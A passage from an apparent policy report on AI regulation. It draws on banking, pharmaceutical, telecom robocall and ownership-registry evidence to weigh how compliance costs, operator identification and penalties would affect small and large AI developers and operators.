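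Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, studied a similar question about new banks. More than a hundred opened in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none in the years after it. In a 2016 article, they concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, although bankers blamed the stricter rules that followed the crisis. The economists used data from 1976 to 2013 to model how interest rates and the economy affect the decision to open a bank. When interest rates are close to zero, a bank earns little from the difference between what it pays depositors and what it charges borrowers, and a new bank has few other sources of income.

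Their explanation implied that new banks would return when rates rose. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, yet fewer than twenty banks a year opened. This suggests that regulation or some other lasting change matters more than their model implied. For example, a finance startup can now rent access to a sponsor bank instead of getting its own charter.

Bankers have recently worried less about regulation. In the survey by CSBS (2025), which 268 banks chose to answer, 75% called regulation a very or extremely important risk, down from 88% a year earlier, and it fell to sixth place among outside risks. The share of banks that had seriously considered an offer to buy them doubled to 12%, and their most common reason was that they were too small to operate efficiently. Compliance and the cost of technology both contribute to that problem. CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) again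 ranks loan profit margins and deposit growth as the top outside risks.

### Drug companies after 1962

Medicines provide the clearest evidence that regulation can help large firms at the expense of small ones. Until 1962 an American drug company could start selling a new medicine 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected that it was unsafe. After the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. Trials became larger, and approval took years.

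The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas examined how this affected companies of different sizes in a 1990 article, *Regulation and Firm Size*. Small companies' research became far less productive, as measured by the new drugs it yielded, while large companies' research suffered only moderately. Large companies benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from the loss of competitors than they lost in research. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this result, although Congress was responding to a disaster, not to a request from the industry.

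Small firms can survive strict approval rules. They now discover more than half of the new drugs that the FDA approves. Investors fund them for years before they sell anything, and many license their drug to a large company or sell themselves to one before the most expensive trials. The approval system leaves room for many small inventors but pushes them to depend on a few large sellers. The FDA waives its application fee, which is over $4 million, for a small company's first drug, but it still requires the trials.

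Small AI developers could follow the same path if a licence required long and expensive tests. They would still build new models, but large companies would own many of them by the time they reached the public.

### Medium-sized firms can bear the heaviest burden

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), by Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, estimates how much of the wage bill went to compliance across the American economy between 2002 and 2014. It combines official data on the occupations of workers at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The share averaged 1.34%, and it rose with the size of the workplace up to about 500 employees before declining. This differs from the studies of banks and medicines, which suggest that the burden falls as firms grow.

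Exemptions probably explain part of this. Federal law does not require companies with fewer than 50 employees to offer family leave, for example, and companies with fewer than 15 are exempt from the main federal law against workplace discrimination. A growing firm loses these exemptions before it is large enough to spread the cost of a compliance department.

The estimates cover employees' wages but omit fees for outside lawyers and consultants. Since small banks rely so much on consultants, this method probably understates the burden on small firms. Still, the estimates show that lawmakers who protect only the smallest firms may leave medium-sized ones at a disadvantage. That could hurt competition more than putting the smallest firms at a disadvantage, because a firm with 500 employees is a more serious rival to the market leader than one with five.

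### Suppliers that drop small customers

A small firm can be forced out of a market without breaking any rule or paying any compliance costs, if a supplier decides that serving it is too risky. In banking this is called de-risking. Banks have to check their customers and report suspicious ones, and they can face huge fines if they miss a money launderer. HSBC, for example, agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012.

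Suppose a bank earns $500 a year from a small money-transfer business, and believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the business will lead to a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1,000 a year, so the bank closes the account even though the customer is almost certainly honest. It keeps a large customer that carries the same risk but brings in $50,000. The cost of checking customers has a similar effect, because a thorough check takes almost as long for a small customer as for a large one. The banks in the 2025 survey attributed a quarter of their compliance costs to money-laundering rules.

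In 2013 Barclays told about 250 British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. Many of them sent migrants' earnings to countries with few banks. Dahabshiil, which handled much of the money going to Somalia, argued in court that Barclays was abusing a dominant position and obtained an order that temporarily kept its account open. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of concerns about money laundering. Worldwide, the number of banks that handle payments for foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although low profits also contributed.

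*Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banks told the GAO that the cost and complexity of anti-money-laundering checks are still a major barrier to serving cannabis businesses. These businesses are unusual because many are legal under state law but not under federal law.

A KYC rule for compute would be more likely to have this result if it punished a cloud company for its customers' conduct as well as for careless checks. Developers liable for every service built on their models would face the same calculation as the bank. The clinic with the dosing chatbot might earn its developer $500 a year in profit but expose it to a lawsuit for millions if a patient died. The developer could refuse all small medical customers and serve only hospital chains, which have their own lawyers and insurance.

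France has a partial remedy for people and companies that cannot get a bank account. They can ask the central bank to choose a bank, which then has to provide basic services. An AI authority could likewise assign a host to an operator that has passed an identity check but was refused by every host. Forcing a developer to serve a medical chatbot whose safety it doubts would be harder to justify.

### Lighter duties for small firms

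The usual response to fixed costs is tiering, which means setting lighter rules for smaller firms. New York's AI law and the proposed FRONTIER Act both include it. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, a 1985 article by William Brock and David Evans, explains the reasoning. A small firm usually causes less total harm than a large one, but a uniform rule can cost it nearly as much to follow. If society gains less from a firm's compliance than the firm spends on it, the firm should have a lighter duty or none.

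The duty at the start of this section can illustrate the idea. Suppose that it prevents harm worth 1% of a firm's revenue. The benefit is greater than the cost if

0.01 × R > $2 million + 0.001 × R

which is true for revenues above about $222 million. Below that level the rule costs more than it achieves, even before counting any damage to competition.

But firms may stay small to avoid the duty. A firm with a 10% profit margin earns $22.2 million just below the threshold. Crossing it costs the firm about $2.2 million, and its profit does not recover until its revenue reaches about $245 million. A firm that expects to grow only to $235 million would earn more by turning customers away, or by splitting in two if the law does not count affiliates together. Brock and Evans therefore argue that lawmakers have to weigh the savings from tiering against the output that firms give up to stay below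 the threshold.

Firms do respond in this way. In France, many labour rules apply from 50 employees, and in the 2000s more than twice as many companies reported 49 employees as 50. Siems cites research showing that American banks near a regulatory threshold grow more slowly than those well below or above it. Lawmakers can soften the effect by phasing in a duty or by having compliance checked less often. A law passed in 2026 lets up to 188 more small American banks be examined every 18 months instead of the usual 12, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*. These banks still have to follow the rules between examinations.

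Tiering by revenue makes sense only if small firms do little harm, which is a reasonable assumption for a restaurant or a bank but less so for an AI developer. A company with no revenue could publish a model that helps someone make a pathogen. For this kind of harm, the threshold should depend on what the model can do, and the state could pay for a small developer's tests instead of exempting it from them.

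### Estimates of what AI laws cost

Published estimates of what AI laws cost appear to be based on assumptions rather than on the accounts of companies that have complied, because most of the laws are too new for such accounts to exist.

The best-known European figures come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and other research groups. It estimated that a company with a high-risk AI system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the internal procedures for testing and documenting its products, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up figure is 16.5% of annual revenue for a startup with €2 million and less than 0.02% for a company with €2 billion. But the researchers based these figures on assumed working hours and wages. Companies that already have such a system, as medical device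 makers do, would pay much less, and the final law allows the smallest firms to use a simplified version. Nobody can check the estimate yet because the rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027.

When California's privacy agency proposed rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits in November 2024, it estimated initial costs of about $7,000 to $93,000 for a small business and $7,000 to $123,000 for a typical one. If that is right, most of the cost is fixed, because a typical business has far more revenue than a small one but would pay at most a third more. The agency narrowed the rules in 2025 and cut its estimate of the total first-year cost by nearly two-thirds. Lawmakers can therefore save small firms a lot of money by deciding carefully which uses to cover.

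In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with a version of New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from about 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $100 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $281,000, which is less than 0.06% of revenue for any company that meets the final law's $500 million revenue threshold. Even if the models underestimated the work tenfold, the law could hardly drive such a company out of the market.

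At the frontier, other costs matter far more than compliance. Renting the chips for one training run at the American threshold would cost about $140 million, so a legal duty that cost $2 million to meet would add 1.4%. Vipra and Korinek argue that the high cost of training a leading model and the low cost of serving another customer already push this part of the market towards a monopoly. They expect intense competition among developers behind the frontier, where prices are lower and a fixed cost is harder to absorb. Compliance costs are therefore most likely to harm competition among the smaller developers, hosts and service providers, which AI laws have so far regulated least.

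### Which features of a duty do the damage

The larger a fixed cost is, the more it hurts small firms, and the banking figures suggest that it can be modest even under strict supervision. Spending an hour on a registration form threatens no one, but a mandatory audit or safety test could threaten small operators unless they are exempt or someone else pays. The number of AI services filed in China has kept growing, which suggests that a test does not have to stop entry, although the figures do not show how many small companies gave up.

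Delay is more dangerous for a company with one product than for a large company that can sell others while it waits. The evidence from medicines combines the effects of delay and expensive trials, so it cannot show which did more harm. But delay has a well-known remedy. The FDA shortened its queue for generic drugs once it had more staff and firm deadlines.

Uncertainty probably explains much of what happened just after the GDPR took effect. Websites dropped small suppliers before any regulator had fined them, and German developers withdrew apps partly because they did not understand the law. Published criteria and early examples of acceptable conduct would help most with this uncertainty. A long period without enforcement also reassures companies, but it weakens accountability.

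Tiering helps small operators least when suppliers pass their liability on to them. Even if a law exempts a small operator from every duty, the operator's cloud company or developer may still drop it for fear of a fine or a lawsuit. To prevent this, the law has to limit the supplier's risk, for instance by protecting a cloud company that properly carried out the required identity check, even if the customer later turns out to be a criminal. The supplier would then have little reason to prefer large customers, if the check is cheap and reliable.

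## Can thousands of operators be identified reliably?

Regulators in other industries have tried to identify large numbers of small firms. The United States keeps a list of more than 11,000 phone companies and is introducing a system that tracks each package of prescription medicine to tens of thousands of pharmacies. For about a year, it required some 32 million companies to report who owned them. Keeping such long lists has been fairly easy, but regulators have found it much harder to make sure that the entries are true and that unlisted firms cannot do business.

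### How a phone company gets on the list

A robocall is an automated call, usually with a recorded message. Many are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, but fraudsters also use them, often displaying a false number so the call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour. Internet calling is so cheap that almost anyone can set up a small phone company, accept a fraudster as a customer and pass the calls to a larger carrier. Congress passed a law against illegal robocalls in 2019, and the FCC opened its Robocall Mitigation Database in April 2021.

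Any company that originates, carries or delivers calls on the American network must file in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. It gives its business details and a contact, states whether it signs its calls, and uploads a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network, including how it checks its customers. It must report any change within ten business days and confirm the whole entry every year by 1 March. *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a set of FCC proposals from July, counts over 11,000 filings, including those of resellers that own no network. As in European telecoms, a company can start without waiting for a decision.

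Signatures are meant to stop callers from displaying false numbers. When a customer makes a call, her phone company checks whether she may use the number and attaches a digitally signed statement with a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed her right to the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means that it received the call from elsewhere and can vouch for neither. The carrier at the other end can then see which company signed the statement. However, *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that the statement is lost if even one carrier along the route does not support the system. Investigators then have to ask one carrier after another where it got the call, a procedure called a traceback. Each carrier must answer within 24 hours.

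### Carriers that must refuse calls

A carrier may accept calls directly only from companies in the database. When the FCC removes a company, other companies have two business days to stop taking its calls, except emergency calls. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) describes a removed company as "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network".

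The FCC therefore only needs power over carriers that want to stay in the American market, and doesn't have to find the company's owner or win a case in a foreign court. It has started to use that power, proposing in April 2026 to fine one carrier, Voxbeam, for passing on calls from a foreign company that was not listed.

The FCC was slow to remove companies with bad filings from its Robocall Mitigation Database. In December 2024 it ordered 2,411 companies to correct their entries within 14 days of the order's official publication or be removed, according to Lerman Senter's *2411 Robocall Mitigation Database Filers Directed to Cure Certification Deficiencies*. Six months later, the trade website Commsrisk found that most had ignored the order and that the FCC had removed relatively few. In August 2025 the FCC removed 1,388 companies in two orders. By July 2026 it had removed more than 1,400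 since the start of 2025, equal to about an eighth of the number still listed. It announced 14 more removals on 2 September (FCC, 2026) and removed another eight companies on 13 November for ignoring traceback requests, as Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*.

Quick removal can also hurt honest companies and their customers. In March 2026 the FCC provisionally readmitted 35 companies it had removed, on condition that they fix their filings. It now proposes requiring removed companies to warn their customers, so that the customers can switch. A hospital that relied on an AI service would need such a warning even more.

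### What the filings contained

The FCC published filings without checking whether they were true or relevant. One company uploaded a tax document instead of its plan. Others sent background material on how signatures work, and one filing contained the personal details of someone unconnected to the company. The FCC suspects that some companies deliberately upload files that its software cannot search. State AG Report's *Bipartisan AG Coalition Urges the FCC to Close Robocall Loophole* lists similar complaints from 47 state attorneys general, including false contact details, blank plans and statements that contradict the company's other filings. The National Association of Attorneys General concluded that the database had done little to keep bad companies out.

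Nobody has published an audit of a random sample of filings, so the share of false ones is unknown. The FCC only asked in July 2026 whether it should start such audits. Such an audit could be small. If inspectors checked 500 random filings and found 10 false ones, they could be 95% confident that between about 1% and 3.6% of all filings, or roughly 100 to 400 of the 11,000, were false.

Removed companies can also return under new names. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies it had already ordered to stop carrying illegal calls. All three had the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people file "dummy" entries for companies that do not yet operate, to have a replacement ready if the FCC removes their first company.

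Regulators can at least remove a company easily once somebody notices that it has made a false statement. Belthrough, for example, had certified under penalty of perjury that it would help investigate illegal calls. Ignoring the FCC contradicted that certification and became a reason to remove it, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). In October the FCC also banned Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods, D'Attaray (2026) reports in *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*. The FCC had accused the company of submitting a falsified authorisation to get telephone numbers.

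The FCC now wants to check more before it publishes an entry. It proposes that companies name everyone who owns 10% or more of them and supply copies of their managers' identity documents. It would also check whether new filings share an address, telephone number or manager with a removed company. A more expensive idea is to require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The bank would examine the company first, and a fraudster would need a new letter for every new name. But an honest newcomer might struggle to get one. The FCC asks whether to waive the requirement for companies that have operated for three years, though newcomers would still have to pay for a letter.

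### What happened to unwanted calls

The number of robocalls has hardly changed since the database opened in 2021. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, counted about 50 billion that year, and its *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) implies about 51 billion a year if June was typical. These totals include legal calls, so fraudulent calls could have fallen. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls more than halved between 2021 and 2024, and WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) also reports a decline in unwanted calls. But people may complain less because their phones block more calls, or because they have given up.

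Fraud remains common. *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls* (Megaw, 2026) reports losses of $2 billion in 2025, and its 29.6 billion figure includes scam texts as well as calls. According to National Law Review, the attorneys general are concerned that scammers have adapted to the signatures by using real, easily obtained numbers, for which a phone company can truthfully sign. The signature then identifies the phone company but not the person who hired it. NAAG's *KYC Reply Comments of (50) State AGs* (2026) quotes the FCC's view that the phone company where a call starts is best placed to stop it, by screening its customers.

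### Asking for an anonymous company

Under international standards, firms that set up companies for others should also find out who the real owner is and obtain proof of identity. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this. They posed as customers who wanted an anonymous company and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

According to Sharman's account in *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014), the researchers used 21 invented identities. Some of these customers appeared harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered to pay extra. The researchers chose at random which email each firm got, so a difference in the replies probably came from the wording.

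*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that 48% of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, such as a certified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. The researchers did not buy the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Mentioning international law had no significant effect overall. Offering extra money made firms less likely to follow the rules. Firms replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those that did reply were less likely to follow the rules.

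Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed requests to 1,639 firms in 176 countries. Firms in OECD countries, most of which are rich, followed the rules significantly less often than firms in either tax havens or developing countries. Firms in tax havens also responded to emails that mentioned international law. A likely reason is that rich governments had pressed tax havens for years to supervise these firms, while in much of the United States anyone could sell companies without a licence or a duty to identify the buyer.

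A customer who wants to stay anonymous needs only one careless firm. If 22% of the firms that reply ask for no identification, he will find one after an average of four to five replies (1 ÷ 0.22). If supervision cut the share to 1%, he would need about a hundred, but he can send a hundred emails in an afternoon. Careful checks by most cloud companies would therefore not be enough to identify AI operators reliably.

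### When the bank is the next to check

A shell company usually needs a bank account, so a careful bank can catch problems missed by the firm that set up the company. But between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through Danske Bank's Estonian branch for customers outside Estonia. Many of these customers were shell companies registered in Britain, and the branch often did not know who was behind them.

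Knowing a customer's name does little good if the bank ignores what the customer does. TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures in its controls. Its automatic monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for about six years, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Some employees joked about how easy it was. Like company-formation firms, banks also have a conflict of interest, because the customers they are supposed to investigate pay them.

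Carriers have an extra duty that reduces this problem. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that the phone companies sending them calls don't pass on large amounts of illegal traffic. A careless phone company can therefore lose its connection even if its customers are happy. The American cloud proposal of 2024 contained a similar duty for foreign resellers. An AI rule could extend this duty to every host, so a customer would gain little by searching for the most careless one.

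### The American ownership registry

A bank or cloud company can more easily check what a customer says about its owners if there is an official record to compare it with. In 2021 Congress ordered the Treasury to create one. From January 2024, most small American companies had to report everyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. Companies with more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in revenue were generally exempt because they were already easier to identify. New York's register of AI developers and the proposed FRONTIER Act, by contrast, cover only large developers.

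The Treasury estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. That is small compared with the fixed costs in the previous section, although it adds up to $2.8 billion for 32 million companies. Many owners were probably more worried about the penalties for deliberately failing to report, which could reach almost $600 a day and two years in prison. Many others had never heard of the rule.

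Several courts blocked enforcement of the beneficial ownership reporting requirement, and on 26 March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, according to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026, and its announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, presented it as relief for small business owners. The Treasury will also delete the information Americans had already reported. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. They make up well under 1% of the companies originally covered.

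The invented shell company that sells a companion chatbot could therefore register in Delaware without reporting its owner to any federal registry. A cloud company that asked for the owner's name would have no official American record to check it against. The Treasury could have reduced the real burden on small firms in other ways, for instance by collecting the information on the form people already file to start a company and sending a warning before any penalty.

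Britain kept its ownership register and started to verify it. The register has been public since 2016, but for years the registrar had to accept almost anything companies filed. In 2018, the campaign group Global Witness found that more than 4,000 listed owners were supposedly under two years old. Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, which they can do online for free, and existing ones had a year to do the same. The requirement covers several million people, so checking the identities of 20,000 AI operators should be feasible.

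Proof of identity still doesn't show that someone is the real owner. *Global Shell Games*, Findley and colleagues' book about their experiment, opens with a New Zealand firm that mass-produced shell companies. One was involved in smuggling North Korean weapons, and others laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel. Lu Zhang, a director on paper, was a real person. A court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address but quickly released her because she clearly knew nothing of any other crime. An investigator who suspects such an arrangement has to trace the money and find out who gives the orders.

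### Serial numbers on medicines

Counterfeit medicines can pass through several wholesalers before they reach a patient. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 addresses this by requiring both the companies and the goods to be identified. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies may trade prescription medicines only with authorised partners. Manufacturers must be registered with the FDA, while wholesalers and pharmacies need a licence, usually from a state. A pharmacy that buys from an unlicensed wholesaler itself breaks the law, even if the medicine is genuine.

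Each package also carries a square barcode with a product code, a serial number, a batch number and an expiry date, as Freyr's *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers* describes. The seller sends the same data electronically. If a package's serial number is not in the data, the pharmacy must set the package aside and investigate. It can also ask the manufacturer whether the number exists. A counterfeiter can copy a genuine number onto a thousand packages, but anyone who compares those packages will notice the duplicates.

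A licence alone is not enough. The drug maker Gilead discovered in 2021 and 2022 that distributors, some of them licensed, had sold pharmacies more than 85,000 bottles of its HIV medicines with forged records of their origin. Some bottles contained a different drug. One patient took an antipsychotic instead and was temporarily unable to speak or walk afterwards. The pharmacies had no quick way to check the records with Gilead. Electronic records for each package are meant to make such checks quick.

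The law originally required these records from November 2023. Connecting thousands of companies' computers proved difficult, so the FDA gave everyone another year and then set separate dates for companies that had already started.

| Who has to comply | End of the FDA's exemption |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
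| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2027 |

A pharmacy counts as small if its owner employs at most 25 full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians, according to FDA's *Exemptions Under Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Small pharmacies were supposed to comply by 27 November 2026, but on 6 August the FDA gave them another year, as ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reports. They don't have to apply for the extra time. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) explains that these pharmacies have fewer resources to build or buy systems that exchange data with their suppliers. The FDA is surveying them to find out what they can manage.

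At the end of 2026 the system therefore has a gap at the last step, where a small pharmacy hands the medicine to a patient. But even these pharmacies may buy only from authorised partners, and their wholesalers already have to keep electronic records. As with the fee exemptions in European telecoms, small companies can still be identified, and only the expensive requirements are delayed.

### Which suppliers could refuse an AI operator

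An AI authority could verify each operator's identity and owner and give it a registration number. Suppliers would look up the number and refuse unlisted operators. The phone and medicine rules show that many suppliers can be involved, since they require thousands of carriers and tens of thousands of pharmacies to refuse unlisted partners. The authority would need a single list and a penalty for suppliers that ignore it.

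Cloud companies, hosts and developers that sell access to models are the obvious candidates to identify operators. They could ask for a registration number on their sign-up forms at little cost.

App stores can stop a service from reaching users. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that app stores in China must verify that an AI companion service complies with the rules before listing it, and that the authorities can take down public AI services that have not filed. The EU requires app stores to collect and check contact details from businesses that sell to consumers. Apple enforced this in February 2025 by removing apps whose developers had not provided these details. The analytics firm Appfigures counted about 135,000 apps disappearing from Apple's European store within days. Many were probably abandoned, but some developers may have left because the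 store would have published their home addresses. An AI register could avoid this by keeping private addresses and owners' personal details confidential, as the FCC proposes to do for phone companies' managers.

The operator of a website chatbot does not need an app store, but usually needs a way to get paid. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments for the pornography site Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of abuse. Within days the site removed millions of videos uploaded by users whose identity it had not verified. However, payment companies can misuse this power or use it too broadly. In July 2025 the game store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones, after pressure from payment companies.

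No single supplier deals with every operator, but several together would miss few careless ones. Suppose 200 operators have not registered, and 80% of them need a host or cloud company that checks registration, 70% a payment company that does, and 60% an app store that does. If these needs were independent, only about five operators (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 2.4%) would need none of the three. In reality the needs are linked, because an operator trying to avoid one check will plan to avoid the others too. The checks would therefore work best against operators that are negligent or that want to reach ordinary customers through ordinary shops.

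The authority has to decide who is on the list, and suppliers should be able to rely on its decisions. If the few companies that run the main app stores and clouds set their own conditions, they could shut out competitors. The FCC has asked whether carriers may rely on its database alone, or must investigate further when they suspect that a listed company is a removed one under a new name. For AI, small operators would be safer if suppliers reported such suspicions to the authority and kept serving the customer until it decided, except in an emergency. Otherwise nervous suppliers would drop customers that looked unusual, as banks have done with money-transfer businesses.

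An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own server, offers it through a website and takes only cryptocurrency needs none of these suppliers. It still needs an internet connection and a web address, so an authority could order internet providers to block the site. But the power to block sites carries the same risk of censorship as China's filing system, and determined users can get around the block.

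## Do penalties reach both small and very large operators?

Once an authority has identified an operator, it still has to make breaking the rules unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual condition in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. An operator that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authority detects and punishes a breach, F is the penalty and G is what the operator gains from the breach.

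Suppose an authority can carry out 50 inspections a year, each inspection finds any breach, and skipping a safety test saves an operator $1 million. With 5 operators, the authority can inspect each one ten times a year, so a penalty slightly above $1 million is enough to deter this. With 1,000 operators, each has a 5% chance of being inspected, so the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

Imposing large fines and inspecting rarely saves the state money, because inspections are expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, but it does little to deter operators that cannot pay. An operator with $2 million in assets cannot pay a $20 million fine. With a 5% chance of inspection, it can expect to lose at most $100,000, so skipping the $1 million test leaves it at least $900,000 better off on average. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem": people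 who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. To deter this operator, the authority would have to inspect more than half of all operators every year. At $20,000 per inspection, increasing the number of inspections from 50 to 500 a year would cost another $9 million annually, or $9,000 per operator.

The example makes small operators look harder to deter than they often are, because it assumes that they gain as much from a breach as large ones do. If 1,000 operators share a market that 5 used to share, many breaches will be worth only 1/200 as much to each of them. The gain is then $5,000, which a $100,000 penalty deters. The assumption holds for duties with a high fixed cost, because skipping one saves a small operator as much as a large one. If the authority replaced the $1 million test with one that cost $20,000, the necessary penalty would fall from $20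 million to $400,000, which the operator could pay. Keeping duties cheap therefore helps enforcement as well as competition.

### Operators that cannot pay

An authority can require a bond, either deposited by the operator in advance or guaranteed by a bank or insurer. The money then remains available even if the owner empties the company's account when an investigation starts. But small companies may be unable to get a large bond. If a guarantor charged 2% a year, a $20 million bond would cost $400,000 a year, and most guarantors would refuse a company with $2 million in assets. A bond that small operators can afford will secure some compensation but will not deter the most profitable breaches.

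Compulsory insurance makes victims more likely to be paid, but it makes operators careful only if insurers can observe their precautions and charge careless operators more. Otherwise, an insured operator has even less to lose than an uninsured one.

Suspension takes away future income, so it can deter even a company with little cash. In June 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) barred Euro Exchange Securities, an international payments company, from all regulated payment services, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Freezes Euro Exchange Securities Over Financial Crime Fears* (2026). Such an order would deter a company that expects to earn $400,000 a year for many years far more than its $2 million in assets suggests. It would do little to deter an owner who planned to close within months, or one who can return under a new name, as some companies removed from the American robocall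 database appear to have done.

Making managers personally liable deals with owners who close a company to avoid its fines. Britain's Information Commissioner fined companies for nuisance calls for years but collected little more than half of what it was owed, partly because directors put their companies into liquidation. Since December 2018 it has been able to fine the directors as well, by up to £500,000 each. An AI authority could do the same, but only if it knows who really runs the company. Otherwise, the fine may fall on someone the owner paid to sign the forms.

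The authority can also inspect the riskiest operators more often. If it uses complaints and past breaches to identify the 80 riskiest of the 1,000 operators, 40 inspections give each of them a 50% chance of a visit. It can use the other 10 inspections on operators chosen at random from the remaining 920, so that every operator has some chance of being inspected. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator limited to small fines can still get many firms to comply if it moves those it catches into a group that it inspects more often. Firms in that group then comply partly to get out of it.

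Some AI breaches are also cheaper to detect than the example assumes. An inspector has to travel to a factory, but an authority could send 200 test questions to each of 1,000 chatbots in an afternoon, for $2,000 at one cent per answer. Such tests would catch a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, but not a company that fails to keep logs. The authority would also have to hide its identity so that operators couldn't make their chatbots behave better during tests. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and American regulators exposed this only in 2015.

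### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how often it favours applicants of each sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the other employers may have done nothing wrong, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor in the decision. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell whether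 either has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Employers also had a financial reason not to publish, because an unfavourable audit could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case much more expensive than the fine. The fine for one continuing violation can reach $547,500 a year, which would persuade many companies to publish if it were likely. But the city relied on complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. Auditors interviewed for a related study reported that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

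The number of small employers does not explain these results, because the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and many of those companies are large. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a search, which ran until November 2024, that found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to manage applications, although the law does not cover all such software.

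The state's auditors later examined how the city enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement manual or consulted the city's technology office.

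If all 17 problems were real, a review had about a 6% chance of finding any given one. At that rate, the chance of punishment in the earlier example would fall from 5% to 0.3%, and the necessary fine would rise from $20 million to $340 million. Training the reviewers would be a much cheaper way to deter breaches. The department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, which include interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools.

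### British payment companies

Payment companies in Britain are licensed, so the FCA knows who they are. They must keep customers' money separate from their own, and the government's compensation scheme does not directly protect that money. The FCA found that payment companies that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 were missing an average of 65% of their customers' funds (cited by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2025).

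That figure covers only companies that failed, which had probably taken worse care of the money than those that survived. But the problem wasn't limited to failed companies. Clifford Chance (2024) reports that the FCA opened cases on about 15% of firms in 2023. The FCA's reform proposals cover about 630 companies, according to the accounting firm Menzies, so 15% would be roughly 95.

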